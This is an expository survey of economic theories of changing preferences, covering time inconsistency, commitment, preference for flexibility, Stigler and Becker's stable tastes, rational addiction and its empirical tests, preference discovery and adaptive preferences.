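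The sophisticated consumer knows at date 0 that two thirds of any savings will be spent at date 1. With logarithmic utility, this affects the benefit of the savings but not the best amount to save, so the consumer also sets aside 6 units and ends up with 6, 4 and 2.

A consumer with fixed tastes who maximised ln c₀ + ⅔ ln c₁ + ⅓ ln c₂ would choose the same amounts as the consumer whose tastes change, at any prices and income, so an observer who saw only the purchases would have no reason to suspect a change of tastes. Offering a locked account could reveal the change, because at date 0 the sophisticated consumer would rather be tied to 6, 3 and 3. Selden and Wei show that naive and sophisticated choices can also coincide for several other kinds of preference, but in general they differ.

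### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond set out the problem without discount rates. He later retold his example in *Rationality in Economics* as a choice about smoking. A teenager first chooses whether to start smoking and, if they start, later chooses whether to stop or continue. At first the teenager would most like to smoke for a few years and then stop, and would rather abstain than smoke for life. But smoking is addictive, and by the second choice they will prefer to continue.

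| Chooser | First decision | Second decision | Rank of the result at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, intending to stop | Continues | Worst |
| Sophisticated | Abstains, expecting to continue if they start | Never faces it | Middle |
| Committed | Starts, after making it impossible to continue | Has no choice left | Best |

Hammond's example of the committed chooser is Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Being tied to the mast was an option that the original decision tree did not contain. The sophisticated chooser has no such option and, in Hammond's view, is playing a game against another person, the addict they would become.

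Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, describes another answer, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990. A resolute chooser starts smoking, resolves to stop, and then stops because of the resolution, even though by then they would rather continue. This gives the best result without the chooser having to restrict their later options. But it requires acting against their current ranking, which an agent who always takes the highest-ranked available option cannot do.

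In Arrow and Debreu's model, everyone is bound in advance, like Odysseus: they make all their decisions at one time and are then legally bound by their contracts. The person who halves later payoffs buys a claim that pays 10 at date 2 and receives the 10. If the market reopens at date 1, they sell the claim for 6 instead. Closing the market therefore changes the outcome, although the textbook argument treats it as a matter of convenience.

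In *On the completeness of complete markets*, Herings and Rohde compared three kinds of complete markets when tastes change: trading everything at the start, trading claims one period ahead, and trading all remaining claims at every date. They found that the standard result, that all three lead to the same allocations, depends on people being sophisticated, an assumption that earlier work had overlooked. Selden and Wei add that when tastes change, an economy may have no competitive equilibrium.

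Holding people to their first plan does not obviously do them good, either. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year one brother dies and the next eldest, who has his own favourites, takes over, so the question of what the family wants has no clear meaning. Strotz suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as they concern dates at least a couple of years away. This would favour the plan to wait for the 10, but he offered it as a rule of thumb and did not settle the deeper question.

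Gaps in a ranking can cause similar trouble even if tastes never change. In an example adapted from Hammond, a buyer prefers a house with a garden to the same house without one, but cannot rank a seaside house against a city house. The buyer must first choose between two estate agents. One offers a city house with a garden or a seaside house without one, and the other offers a seaside house with a garden or a city house without one. The buyer goes to the first agent, intending to take the city house. Once there, they have no preference between the two houses on offer and may take the seaside house, although they could have had the same house with a garden from the second agent. To avoid this, they must keep in mind an option they have already given up.

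### New information with the same tastes

Donaldson and Selden (1981) argued in *Arrow-Debreu Preferences and the Reopening of Contingent Claims Markets* that people whose tastes stay the same and who can rank every option may still want to trade again, simply because they have learned which events occurred and adjusted their probabilities.

Their example has two people and three dates. At date 1, people learn which of two equally likely events has happened, here called a wet season (W) and a dry season (D). After a wet season, the harvest at date 2 is equally likely to be good (G) or bad (B). After a dry season, there is nothing more to learn. At date 0, the three final states, WG, WB and D, therefore have probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Both people agree on these probabilities and trade claims on every event at date 0.

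Call the two people Rosa and Sam again, but with new preferences. Rosa ranks plans by

−[1/c₀]² − [½/c₁(W) + ½/c₁(D)]² − [¼/c₂(WG) + ¼/c₂(WB) + ½/c₂(D)]².

Sam ranks them by the same expression without the squares:

−1/c₀ − ½/c₁(W) − ½/c₁(D) − ¼/c₂(WG) − ¼/c₂(WB) − ½/c₂(D).

Both rankings are complete and transitive, and both people always want more and dislike risk. Sam maximises expected utility, since each of his terms depends on consumption in only one event and he multiplies it by that event's probability. Rosa does not, because she averages over all the events at a date before she squares the result, so the value of a little more consumption in one event depends on what she would consume in the others.

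Suppose the equilibrium gives Rosa 2 units at date 1 if the season is wet, 1 unit at date 1 if it is dry, and 2 units at date 2 in either case. Her bracket for date 1 is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, and her bracket for date 2 is ½. The value she places on a little extra consumption is proportional to the bracket times the probability, divided by the square of the amount she already has. In a wet season, the probability and the amount are the same at both dates, so only the brackets differ, and she values a small extra amount at date 1 one and a half times as highly as the same amount at date 2. Because the allocation is an equilibrium, Sam values them in the same ratio.

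Now the season turns out to be wet. If Rosa keeps her original ranking and fills in the amounts planned for a dry season, her ratio is still 1.5 and she has no reason to trade, as the textbook claim requires. But the ratio is above 1 only because she would have been short of goods at date 1 in a dry season that did not occur. Her ranking also gives the dry season a probability of one half, although she knows it did not happen. Donaldson and Selden thought it arbitrary to make people ignore information they know they will have when they decide.

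If Rosa instead raises the probability of a wet season to 1 and the probability of each harvest to ½, both brackets become ½, and her ratio falls to 1. She would now give up a little consumption at date 1 for slightly more than the same amount at date 2. Sam's ratio is still 1.5, so both gain if Rosa gives him a small quantity at date 1 and he promises her 1.25 times as much at date 2. They want the market to reopen, although their tastes haven't changed.

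This cannot happen if both maximise expected utility. The terms for a dry season are separate from the others, so they drop out once people know the season is wet. The remaining probabilities then double, from ½ to 1 and from ¼ to ½, so their ratios stay the same.

Agreement about the probabilities also matters. Ross Starr showed in 1973 that, among people who maximise expected utility, the best allocations before and after the uncertainty is resolved coincide only if everyone holds the same beliefs. Suppose Sam thought a wet season had a probability of ½ and Rosa thought ¼. When it arrives, the value of wet-season goods relative to date-0 goods doubles for Sam and quadruples for Rosa, so the two no longer value them in the same ratio, as they did when they traded. The date-0 goods are gone by then, so this difference alone gives them nothing to exchange. But with hindsight they would have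 divided their consumption differently between the two dates.

Real people have preferences like Rosa's. Lotito describes a 1968 argument by Howard Raiffa that uses a pattern of choices called the Allais paradox. A person has an 11 per cent chance of getting to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with 10 chances in 11 and nothing otherwise. They have an 89 per cent chance of getting a fixed prize instead. People typically plan to take the certain million if the fixed prize is $1 million, but to gamble if it is nothing. Once they know that they will not get the fixed prize, the remaining choice is the same in both cases, so anyone who then considers only what they can still get must abandon one of the two plans.

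Rosa could also foresee her change of ranking and allow for it when she trades at date 0. Donaldson and Selden agree that such a sophisticated plan would need no revision. In general, however, no transitive ranking at date 0 will account for the plan she then chooses, so although she would keep to it, she would no longer behave like an agent with a single fixed ranking.

### Writing tastes into the state

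Economists usually reconcile the model with changing tastes by counting future tastes as part of the state of the world. Suppose Rosa is unsure whether she will want tea or coffee on a rainy day. Economists can divide "rain" into two states, "rain, and Rosa prefers tea" and "rain, and Rosa prefers coffee". She buys a claim on tea in the first state and on coffee in the second, so her ranking at date 0 accounts for the change just as it can account for tastes that vary with the weather.

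To buy these claims, Rosa must decide how much a drink matters in a life in which she loves coffee, compared with one in which she loves tea. The more weight she gives one life, the more she spends on claims for it. Her later rankings cannot settle the weights, because they cover drinks and not lives with different tastes, so she needs some present standard for comparing the two lives. Strotz had already noticed this difficulty. He described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and thought comparing their interests was as hard as comparing those of different people.

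The person making the plan must also accept her later tastes. Rosa is happy for her future self to have coffee if that is what she will want, so her present and later rankings agree within each state. Hammond's teenager, however, does not want a future addicted self to have cigarettes. Adding "and is addicted" to the description of the state does not remove this conflict, because the teenager will buy no cigarettes for that state and the addict will try to buy some when it arrives. Addiction is also not a state in the usual sense, since the teenager can prevent it. A model could instead rank whole histories of smoking, including the effect of past cigarettes on present enjoyment, as the later theory of rational addiction does.

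Rosa would also struggle to insure herself against a change in her own tastes. Suppose she could pay 50p for a security that pays £1 if she comes to prefer coffee. She would collect the pound simply by saying that she now preferred it, and no court could prove otherwise, so nobody would sell her the security on those terms. Traders can make contracts only about events that they can all observe, and they cannot observe Rosa's tastes. A security tied to the price of coffee would offer some protection if everyone's tastes shifted, because the price is public, but a change in Rosa's tastes alone would hardly affect the price.

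### Choosing the menu before the meal

Rosa doesn't need a contract about her tastes if she can keep both drinks available and choose later. Strotz had observed that people pay for options because they are uncertain about their future tastes. Kreps (1979) turned this into a theory in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, where the agent first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it.

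Suppose a diner books a restaurant in the morning without knowing how hungry they will be in the evening. One restaurant serves only salad, another serves only steak, and a third serves both. The diner thinks that a light appetite and a large one are equally likely, and the dishes have these utilities:

| Appetite | Salad | Steak |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 4 |
| Large | 2 | 8 |

The menu with only salad has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 2, or 6. The menu with only steak also comes to 6. With both dishes available, the diner will choose salad if they have a light appetite and steak if they have a large one, so the menu is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8, or 9. Someone who already knew their taste would value a menu only by its best dish, so for them the menu with both dishes would be worth no more than the better of the two single-dish menus.

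Kreps reasoned in the opposite direction, from the ranking of menus to the tastes. He assumed that this ranking is complete and transitive, and that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu taken from it. He also assumed that if adding a dish to a menu makes it no better, adding the same dish to a larger menu that contains the first makes that no better either. For a finite number of dishes, he proved that an agent who meets these conditions behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

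V(M) = Σ max u(x, s),

where s runs over the possible future tastes, and the maximum is over the dishes x on the menu. The function u already includes the weight of each taste. No court has to discover the diner's appetite, because the diner acts on it by ordering.

Gorno and Natenzon's *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* drops Kreps's assumption about adding a dish to a larger menu. Without it, an agent who merely never prefers a smaller menu behaves as if extremely pessimistic about which tastes they will have. So paying for a longer menu does not by itself show that someone assigns probabilities to their future tastes the way the diner does.

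Even under Kreps's assumptions, the ranking of menus cannot reveal those probabilities. Suppose the diner expects only a 20 per cent chance of a light appetite, with utilities of 25 for salad and 10 for steak in that case. With a large appetite, the utilities are 1.25 and 5. The three menus are again worth 6, 6 and 9. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) points out that standard models of flexibility cannot separate tastes from beliefs about tastes. He separates them by letting the choice of menu also depend on events that others can observe.

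Kreps's agent never wants fewer options, so the model can't describe Odysseus or anyone who books the salad restaurant to avoid temptation. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory to people who sometimes prefer to restrict their own choices. Giving the agent a richer set of menus to choose from also let them identify a unique set of possible future tastes, which Kreps's version does not allow.

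In both versions, the diner's tastes about dinner may change, but their morning ranking of menus is taken as given. That ranking already contains a weight for every appetite, and it determines which booking is better. If the diner comes to care less about their hungry evenings before making the booking, the theory takes the new ranking as given and does not explain how it changed.

The theory also does not guarantee that the diner has foreseen every taste they may have. Kreps suggested in 1992 that his model could describe people who know that something unforeseen may happen. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, studied the choice of menu together with what the agent later orders, and worked out when the two match. If the diner's forecast is correct and they order salad on one evening in five, the probability of a light appetite is 20 per cent, not 50.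 They also described an agent who overlooks some future tastes. A diner who has never imagined wanting fish will see no reason to pay for a menu that includes it, but may want it when the evening comes.

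## Explaining changed behaviour with unchanged tastes, from 1977

Strotz, Hammond and Kreps accepted that tastes vary and asked how people should plan for it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists do not need to suppose that tastes vary at all. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually quote it to end an argument that has come down to a difference in taste, because nobody can reason another person into liking something. Stigler and Becker instead proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

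Stigler and Becker's main argument is about method. Suppose people buy less tea than they used to, although its price and their incomes appear unchanged. If an economist concludes that they now like tea less, he has reached what Stigler and Becker call "the terminus of the argument" and, under Friedman's division of labour, leaves the question to psychologists. An economist who assumes constant tastes has to keep looking for a price or an income that did change, perhaps in a form that is hard to see.

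Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove the assumption directly, and listed questions it had not yet helped to answer, such as why societies with polygynous families have become so rare. They defended it by explaining, without a change in tastes, four kinds of behaviour that seem to contradict it: addiction, habit, responses to advertising, and fashion.

### Music and heroin

The explanations depend on moving the fixed ranking from the things people buy to the things they make with them. A household combines goods, its members' time and their skills to produce what it ultimately wants, such as health or the enjoyment of music. If Z₁ to Zₘ are the amounts of these products, the household maximises

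U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs).

The enjoyment of music has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. It has no market price because nobody sells it. The shadow price can change while every market price stays the same.

Marshall attributed the growing love of music to the listener becoming a different person. Stigler and Becker attributed it to a growing skill, which they called consumption capital. Suppose someone's time is worth £12 an hour, and M units of musical enjoyment a week are always worth 24√M pounds to them. At first they know little about music, and an hour of listening produces one unit of enjoyment, at a cost of £12. They listen for one hour a week, because a second unit would cost another £12 but add less than that in value.

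After some years they can follow a fugue, and an hour of listening produces two units. A unit now costs £6, so the best amount is 4 units, which take two hours. They listen more and get more enjoyment, although the formula 24√M has not changed.

Listening time increases in this example because demand is elastic, meaning that consumption changes proportionally more than the price. Halving the shadow price quadrupled consumption. If consumption had risen by only 40 per cent, the skilled listener would have enjoyed more music in less time.

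A listener who looks ahead has a further reason to start early, because listening now makes later listening more productive. In Stigler and Becker's equation, the shadow price is therefore the value of the time spent listening minus the value of the time that the added skill will save later. This saving shrinks as fewer years remain, so older people have less reason to build or maintain the skill. Education may also make the skill easier to acquire, which would explain why educated people listen more to the music that is popular among them.

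Heroin works the other way, because past use makes each dose less effective. Suppose a dose costs £4 and at first produces one unit of euphoria, and E units a week are worth 100 − 36/E pounds to the user. The user takes 3 doses a week and gets 3 units. Later a dose produces only a quarter of a unit, so a unit costs £16. The best amount is then 1.5 units, which takes 6 doses. The user now takes twice as much heroin for half the euphoria, though the utility function has not changed.

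Use grows here because demand for euphoria is inelastic. Quadrupling the shadow price only halves consumption. If the user valued euphoria by the music lover's formula, use would fall from 9 doses to just over 2. Stigler and Becker conclude from this that use grows with exposure because demand was insensitive to price to begin with, which reverses the usual view that addiction makes people insensitive to the price of heroin. It also follows that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or imprisoning those who sell it, mostly takes money from addicts and does little to reduce their use.

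Someone who foresees the damage will take it into account before the first dose and may never take one. Stigler and Becker argue that a person who foresees it accurately and takes heroin anyway is better off than if the law had prevented them. They call this addiction harmful only in the sense that it makes future euphoria harder to produce.

### Habits, advertisements and fashions

A habit can save the time and trouble of making a decision. Suppose a shopper pays about £10 for something each week, searching for the cheapest seller costs £5 in time and effort, and the price at the chosen seller rises by 1 per cent with each purchase. If C is the cost of a search, p the price and δ the rate of increase, the cheapest policy is to search about once every √(2C/(δp)) purchases, which here is once in ten. In the other nine weeks the shopper seems to be acting from habit. Stigler and Becker explain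 in a similar way why the young adapt faster when a country modernises. Older people have invested in skills suited to the old conditions and have fewer years in which to profit from new ones, so they would change less even if their tastes were the same as those of the young.

Advertising was the hardest case politically, because John Kenneth Galbraith had argued in the 1950s that its central function was to create wants. Stigler and Becker treat it as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied". If a consumer wants prestige and an advertisement persuades them that a necklace confers twice as much as they thought, the shadow price of prestige from the necklace halves and they may buy it. But this treats a false belief about the necklace as a lower price, and Galbraith could reply that the seller still created the desire to buy it.

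Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains fashion by a constant desire for social distinction. When other people buy new clothes, anyone who keeps wearing old ones loses some distinction and has to spend more to restore it. The theory implies that people in rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same.

### Rational addiction

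Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the heroin example into a general model. Utility at each moment is u(y, c, S), where c is current use of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that past use has built up. The effects of past use wear off at a rate δ, so the stock changes according to

dS/dt = c − δS.

For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers utility, so the same dose satisfies less. A larger stock can also raise the benefit of one more dose, which makes people want to continue.

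Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. A craving alone is not enough for this, because a person who looks ahead also counts the future harm of each dose as part of its price. Near a steady level of use, they show that the person is potentially addicted exactly when

(σ + 2δ) · a > b,

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, a measures how much the stock raises the benefit of another dose, and b measures how quickly additions to the stock become more harmful as it grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to addiction. Stigler and Becker had thought that stable preferences, applied consistently, ruled out discounting the future altogether, but Becker and Murphy allowed people to discount it as heavily as they like, provided that they do so at a constant rate. Their consumers carry out their plans, unlike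 Hammond's potential addict.

A strong enough addiction has a threshold. Someone whose stock is just below it gradually gives up, while someone just above it uses more and more until they reach a high, steady level. A temporary shock can push a person over the threshold. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who became addicted under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. Most stopped when they came home, but many did not. The model also implies that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey", and that a permanent price rise reduces use more in the long run than at first.

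Its most distinctive prediction is that a smoker who expects cigarettes to cost more next year will cut down now. Part of the benefit of smoking today is that it makes next year's cigarettes more rewarding, and this is worth less to someone who expects to smoke fewer of them. A myopic smoker, who ignores the future, will not react until the price goes up.

### Do people cut down before the price rises?

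Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, using annual cigarette sales in the American states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated that a one-year price rise of 10 per cent reduces smoking by 3 per cent that year, 1.5 per cent the year after and about 0.7 per cent the year before. In the version published in 1994, the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response. Most studies of other addictive goods gave similar support.

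The same method gives the wrong answer for goods that nobody is addicted to. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to milk, eggs and oranges and found that all three appeared to be rationally addictive. Using simulated data, they showed that this is likely whenever sales of a good change slowly from year to year. The false result for milk disappears when the equation relates current use to only one earlier period.

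Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, doubted that smokers could have known next year's price. State legislatures enacted only 8 of the 160 cigarette tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. When they allowed smoking in each state to follow its own trend, Gruber and Köszegi found that next year's tax no longer appeared to reduce this year's smoking. They designed a better test using the months after a tax increase was enacted but before it took effect, when smokers could know about it but were not yet paying it.

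Cigarette sales rose in the months before an announced tax increase took effect because people stocked up. In California, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a large tax increase. To measure smoking itself, Gruber and Köszegi used birth records, which since 1989 had stated how much each mother smoked. Among these women, an announced tax increase large enough to raise the price by 10 per cent reduced smoking by about 1.8 per cent before it took effect. This is good evidence against complete myopia, at least for new mothers. However, Rees-Jones and Rozema later found in *Price Isn't Everything* (2019) that cigarette tax increases tend to coincide with more media coverage of smoking, more money for anti-smoking programmes and new restrictions on where people may smoke. These could explain some of the early fall in smoking. Gruber and Köszegi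 had checked Boston newspapers before two of the increases and found no rise in anti-smoking advertisements, but they called this check casual.

Experiments avoid the problem by assigning the future change at random. In *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues gave households in rural India soap dispensers with hidden sensors and told some of them in advance that their handwashing would be monitored. These households washed more before the monitoring began. Their 2017 draft, *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, reports a difference of 39 per cent. Households that expected the rewards for washing to triple did not wash more beforehand, but the tripling had little effect even once it came, so they had little to prepare for.

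Social media users responded much less to what they foresaw. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and offered some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of six kinds of app over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. Participants predicted this lasting effect accurately, but in the three weeks between the announcement and the first payments, they reduced their use by only 12 per cent of what the forward-looking model implies.

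Even a strong early response would not show that tastes are stable. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model, in which smokers look ahead but overvalue the present in the way Strotz described, so they plan to quit and then don't. This model also predicts less smoking before a tax rise, and their data could not distinguish between the two. Other evidence favours the second model. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of those had quit by then. Some people trying to quit use bets to commit themselves, and participants in one study tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their daily limit. People who keep to their plans would not need such a penalty. In Becker and Murphy's model, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to others, whereas Gruber and Köszegi estimated that the best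 tax in their second model is at least a dollar a pack higher.

### A finding or a convention?

One objection to consumption capital is that an unobserved factor can reconcile any behaviour with stable preferences. If someone ignored opera for thirty years and now goes every week, they must have acquired the capital for it, but the only evidence of this capital is that they go. Jacobs concludes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. In 1973, Becker and Robert Michael had made the same complaint about appeals to changing tastes, arguing that economists can use them to explain any observation and learn nothing from doing so.

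Stigler and Becker answered that economists should choose whichever of the two approaches yields more useful results, a comparison they called "comparative analytical productivities". They accepted that they had partly translated unstable tastes into variables that describe how households produce things, but thought this worthwhile because economists have known rules for how prices and incomes affect behaviour, such as that people buy less of a thing when it costs more, and have no such rules for tastes.

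This answer is convincing only where the hidden stock has consequences that someone can check without first assuming them. The prediction about future prices was valuable because it could have failed, and with social media it largely did. The opera-goer story makes no such prediction until someone specifies how the capital builds up and what else it affects. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) sets a stricter test. It assumes that people value certain characteristics of goods, that some of these are habit-forming, and that only the previous period's consumption affects the habit. It then works out which combinations of prices and purchases no stable utility function of this kind could produce, and checks each household separately. The method lets tastes differ between households, so it drops Stigler and Becker's claim that everyone's tastes are much the same.

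In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley distinguishes three models by what can change. In the simplest, a person's preferences between actions change only because they receive new information. In the second, their prior beliefs can also change, but what they fundamentally want stays fixed. In the third and most general, what they fundamentally want can change too. Stigler and Becker's programme relies on economists seldom needing this third model.

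Becker and Murphy answered two further objections to their theory of addiction. The first was that a rational addict would be happy, while real addicts are often miserable. They replied that people often become addicted because a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. This removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why so many addicts say they want to stop. The second objection was that "a larger stock" is just another name for "changed tastes". Becker and Murphy replied that rival theories describe two personalities fighting for control, one of which joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other, while the addict in their theory has a single plan and uses more today when expecting to use more tomorrow. The two accounts do make different predictions, but the torn dollar bills fit the rival account better.

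### Two questions, two rankings

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a different problem in 1971. They gave 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each bet was worth just under $4 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would accept for each.

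Many students chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Suppose one of them would sell the safer bet for $4 and the riskier one for $6. This student prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, values the riskier one the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safer bet. These preferences form a circle, like the stamp collector's, so no single ranking fits all the student's answers. Consumption capital does little to explain this, because a student's skill at enjoying bets hardly changes between the two questions.

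Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that when people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. Many psychologists concluded more broadly that people construct preferences when asked for them, using methods that depend on the question. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had too little reason to think carefully. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money at stake, and the reversals were at least as common.

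### Preferences that people have to discover

In 1996 Plott proposed another way to defend stable preferences. He suggested that people have stable preferences but do not know them until they have experience of the things they are choosing between. With practice and feedback, they make fewer mistakes and their choices stabilise. On this view, the answers of a student who has never priced a bet reveal little about their preferences. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) describes and tests Plott's proposal.

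Several experiments fit this account. Delaney and colleagues report a 2006 study in which van de Kuilen and Wakker found that people made the choices seen in the Allais paradox less often when they saw the outcome of each choice, while repetition without feedback made no difference. Jacobs describes a 1990 study in which Chu and Chu took money from people with circular preferences by trading with them, and these people then began to choose consistently. But losing money this way gives people a reason to make their answers consistent, whether or not they had a ranking to discover.

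If Plott is right, the fixed-preference model describes someone buying their usual bread better than it describes someone choosing a first career. It would also poorly describe people on the first day of Arrow and Debreu's economy, because they must rank goods they have never tried.

Delaney and colleagues asked whether people who have to discover their preferences would ever finish discovering them. In their online experiment, 646 people played 10 or 20 rounds, spending a small budget in each round on bread and nine fruits with made-up names. A unit of bread always earned 65 points, which the experimenters later exchanged for money. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess at it until they bought that fruit.

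Participants changed their minds mostly in the early rounds and then settled into steady patterns, but many never tried some of the fruits. Suppose a fruit is worth 78 points and a participant first guesses 55. They may buy bread every time and never learn of the mistake. If the fruit is worth 55 and they guess 78, they will probably buy it once and find out. Experience therefore corrects guesses that are too high more often than guesses that are too low, so participants undervalued the fruits on average. Their choices had become stable but were not the best ones for them. Because the experimenters assigned the values, the study shows how discovery could stop early, but not whether people have a ranking of real goods to discover.

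Records of what consumers buy over longer periods rarely contradict a stable ranking, but Jacobs points out that incomes were mostly rising in these data. A contradiction requires someone to choose A when they could afford B, and later B when they could still afford A. People who grow richer mostly buy things they could not afford before, so this rarely happens. Laboratory experiments can deliberately set up choices where a contradiction is possible, and they find many.

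Delaney and colleagues cite studies from 2008 and 2017 that found some stability over time and preferences that varied predictably with people's circumstances. In 2015 Chuang and Schechter found very little stability over several years among people in developing countries, except in self-reported social preferences, and suspected that the experimental measures were at fault. A field experiment that borrowed Stigler and Becker's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), randomly changed people's opportunities and then retested the participants. Their attitudes to risk and competition fitted a stable ranking that takes circumstances into account, but their confidence seemed to depend on their past experiences. The participants also differed considerably, contrary to Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are much the same for everyone.

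## Judging welfare when wants adapt, 1982–2024

Suppose people in one town work six hours a day and earn enough for a modest life, while people in another work nine hours and earn much more. People who have lived in the six-hour town for years value their free evenings and would refuse to work longer, while people in the nine-hour town value what their wages buy and would find long evenings dull. Each town's residents prefer their own arrangement, which may be Pareto efficient by their preferences. An economist who judges arrangements only by how well they satisfy preferences cannot say which is better.

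Von Weizsäcker calls this the comparability problem. It can arise within one person as well as between two groups that disagree. Someone may dread moving from the six-hour town to the nine-hour town and, five years later, refuse to go back.

Among modern economists, Trygve Haavelmo raised the subject of changing tastes in his 1944 doctoral dissertation, and a few others, including Strotz, took it up in journals in the 1950s. Albert and Hahnel give this history in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. They also quote a 1971 article in which von Weizsäcker asked whether the efficiency theorems are relevant if the economy influences tastes. Herbert Gintis, who published on the subject from 1972, criticised economists for judging institutions only by how efficiently they supply goods. He traced this habit to John Stuart Mill, who thought that political and cultural institutions affect how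 people's tastes develop but assumed that economic institutions do not.

Gintis compared a steel plant with Alcoholics Anonymous. In both, people achieve together what they could not achieve alone, but economists usually count only the steel. He then imagined a society that cared mainly about spiritual growth. Its experts would study in detail how to organise people for that purpose, leave them to arrange food and shelter informally, and conclude that a traditional, non-industrial society was ideal. Gintis used the example to show that the choice of what to measure can decide in advance which society is judged better, not to recommend spiritual growth as the goal.

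Later writers used the term "adaptive preferences" but disagreed about whether such preferences can serve as a standard for judging welfare. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that people's wants shrink to fit what they can get, which is a reason to distrust those wants as a standard. Von Weizsäcker argued that preferences can still serve as a standard because people come to favour what they are used to. To keep the two ideas apart, the process that worried Elster can be called sour-grapes adaptation, and von Weizsäcker's hypothesis preference conservatism.

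### The fox and the grapes

Elster (1982), in the essay *Sour grapes*, asked why the satisfaction of wants should decide what a society does if people adjust their wants to what is possible. The title comes from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, because the fox does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them. Elster explains in the chapter of the same name in his 1983 book that this makes it hard to defend keeping the grapes from the fox by pointing to his preferences.

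The fox in the fable is wrong about the grapes, which are ripe, and someone could correct him by giving him one. If he had instead stopped wanting grapes without believing anything false about them, information could not correct him, and his preferences might be complete and transitive both before and after the change. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes two theories of rationality in Elster's work. The thin theory is close to the economist's model of preferences and available options, and the fox can satisfy it. The broad theory also requires the beliefs and preferences themselves to be rational.

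A preference that changes with circumstances can reflect learning rather than sour grapes. Elster's test for learning is whether the change would reverse if the options changed back. Someone who moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer city life has learned something if they would still prefer the city after moving back. If they would soon prefer the country again, their preference was only following their situation. Elster thought the informed preference was the better basis for social choice. The test is hard to apply because few people move back and forth, and a change can be permanent for other reasons, such as addiction. It also can't be used to judge which place is better if people's preferences reverse each time they move.

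Elster also made an exception for character planning, where people deliberately reshape their wants to fit their limits. For example, a runner with a permanent knee injury might try to become fond of swimming. Elster observed that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, whereas people like the fox lower their opinion of what they cannot have, often more than necessary.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible ways in Elster's book to separate sour-grapes adaptation from deliberate planning, and rejects them all. Elster calls sour-grapes adaptation "purely causal", but the runner's planning has causes too. He says it happens behind the person's back, but hunger and the wish to sleep also arise that way, and nobody finds them suspect. He also says that unconscious drives shape the fox's wants, while planners are guided by preferences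 about which preferences to have. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but also wants not to have such disobedient wishes. If she suppresses her dislike of the dishes, she is acting on a preference about her preferences, but this hardly seems to make her freer.

Elster defined autonomous wants as those not formed by irrational processes. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is to say which processes undermine it. He proposes that sour-grapes adaptation is objectionable because its explanation has to stay hidden from the person. The fox could not go on calling the grapes sour if he saw that he did so only because they were out of reach, but the runner can know why she took up swimming and still enjoy it.

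### People who expect little

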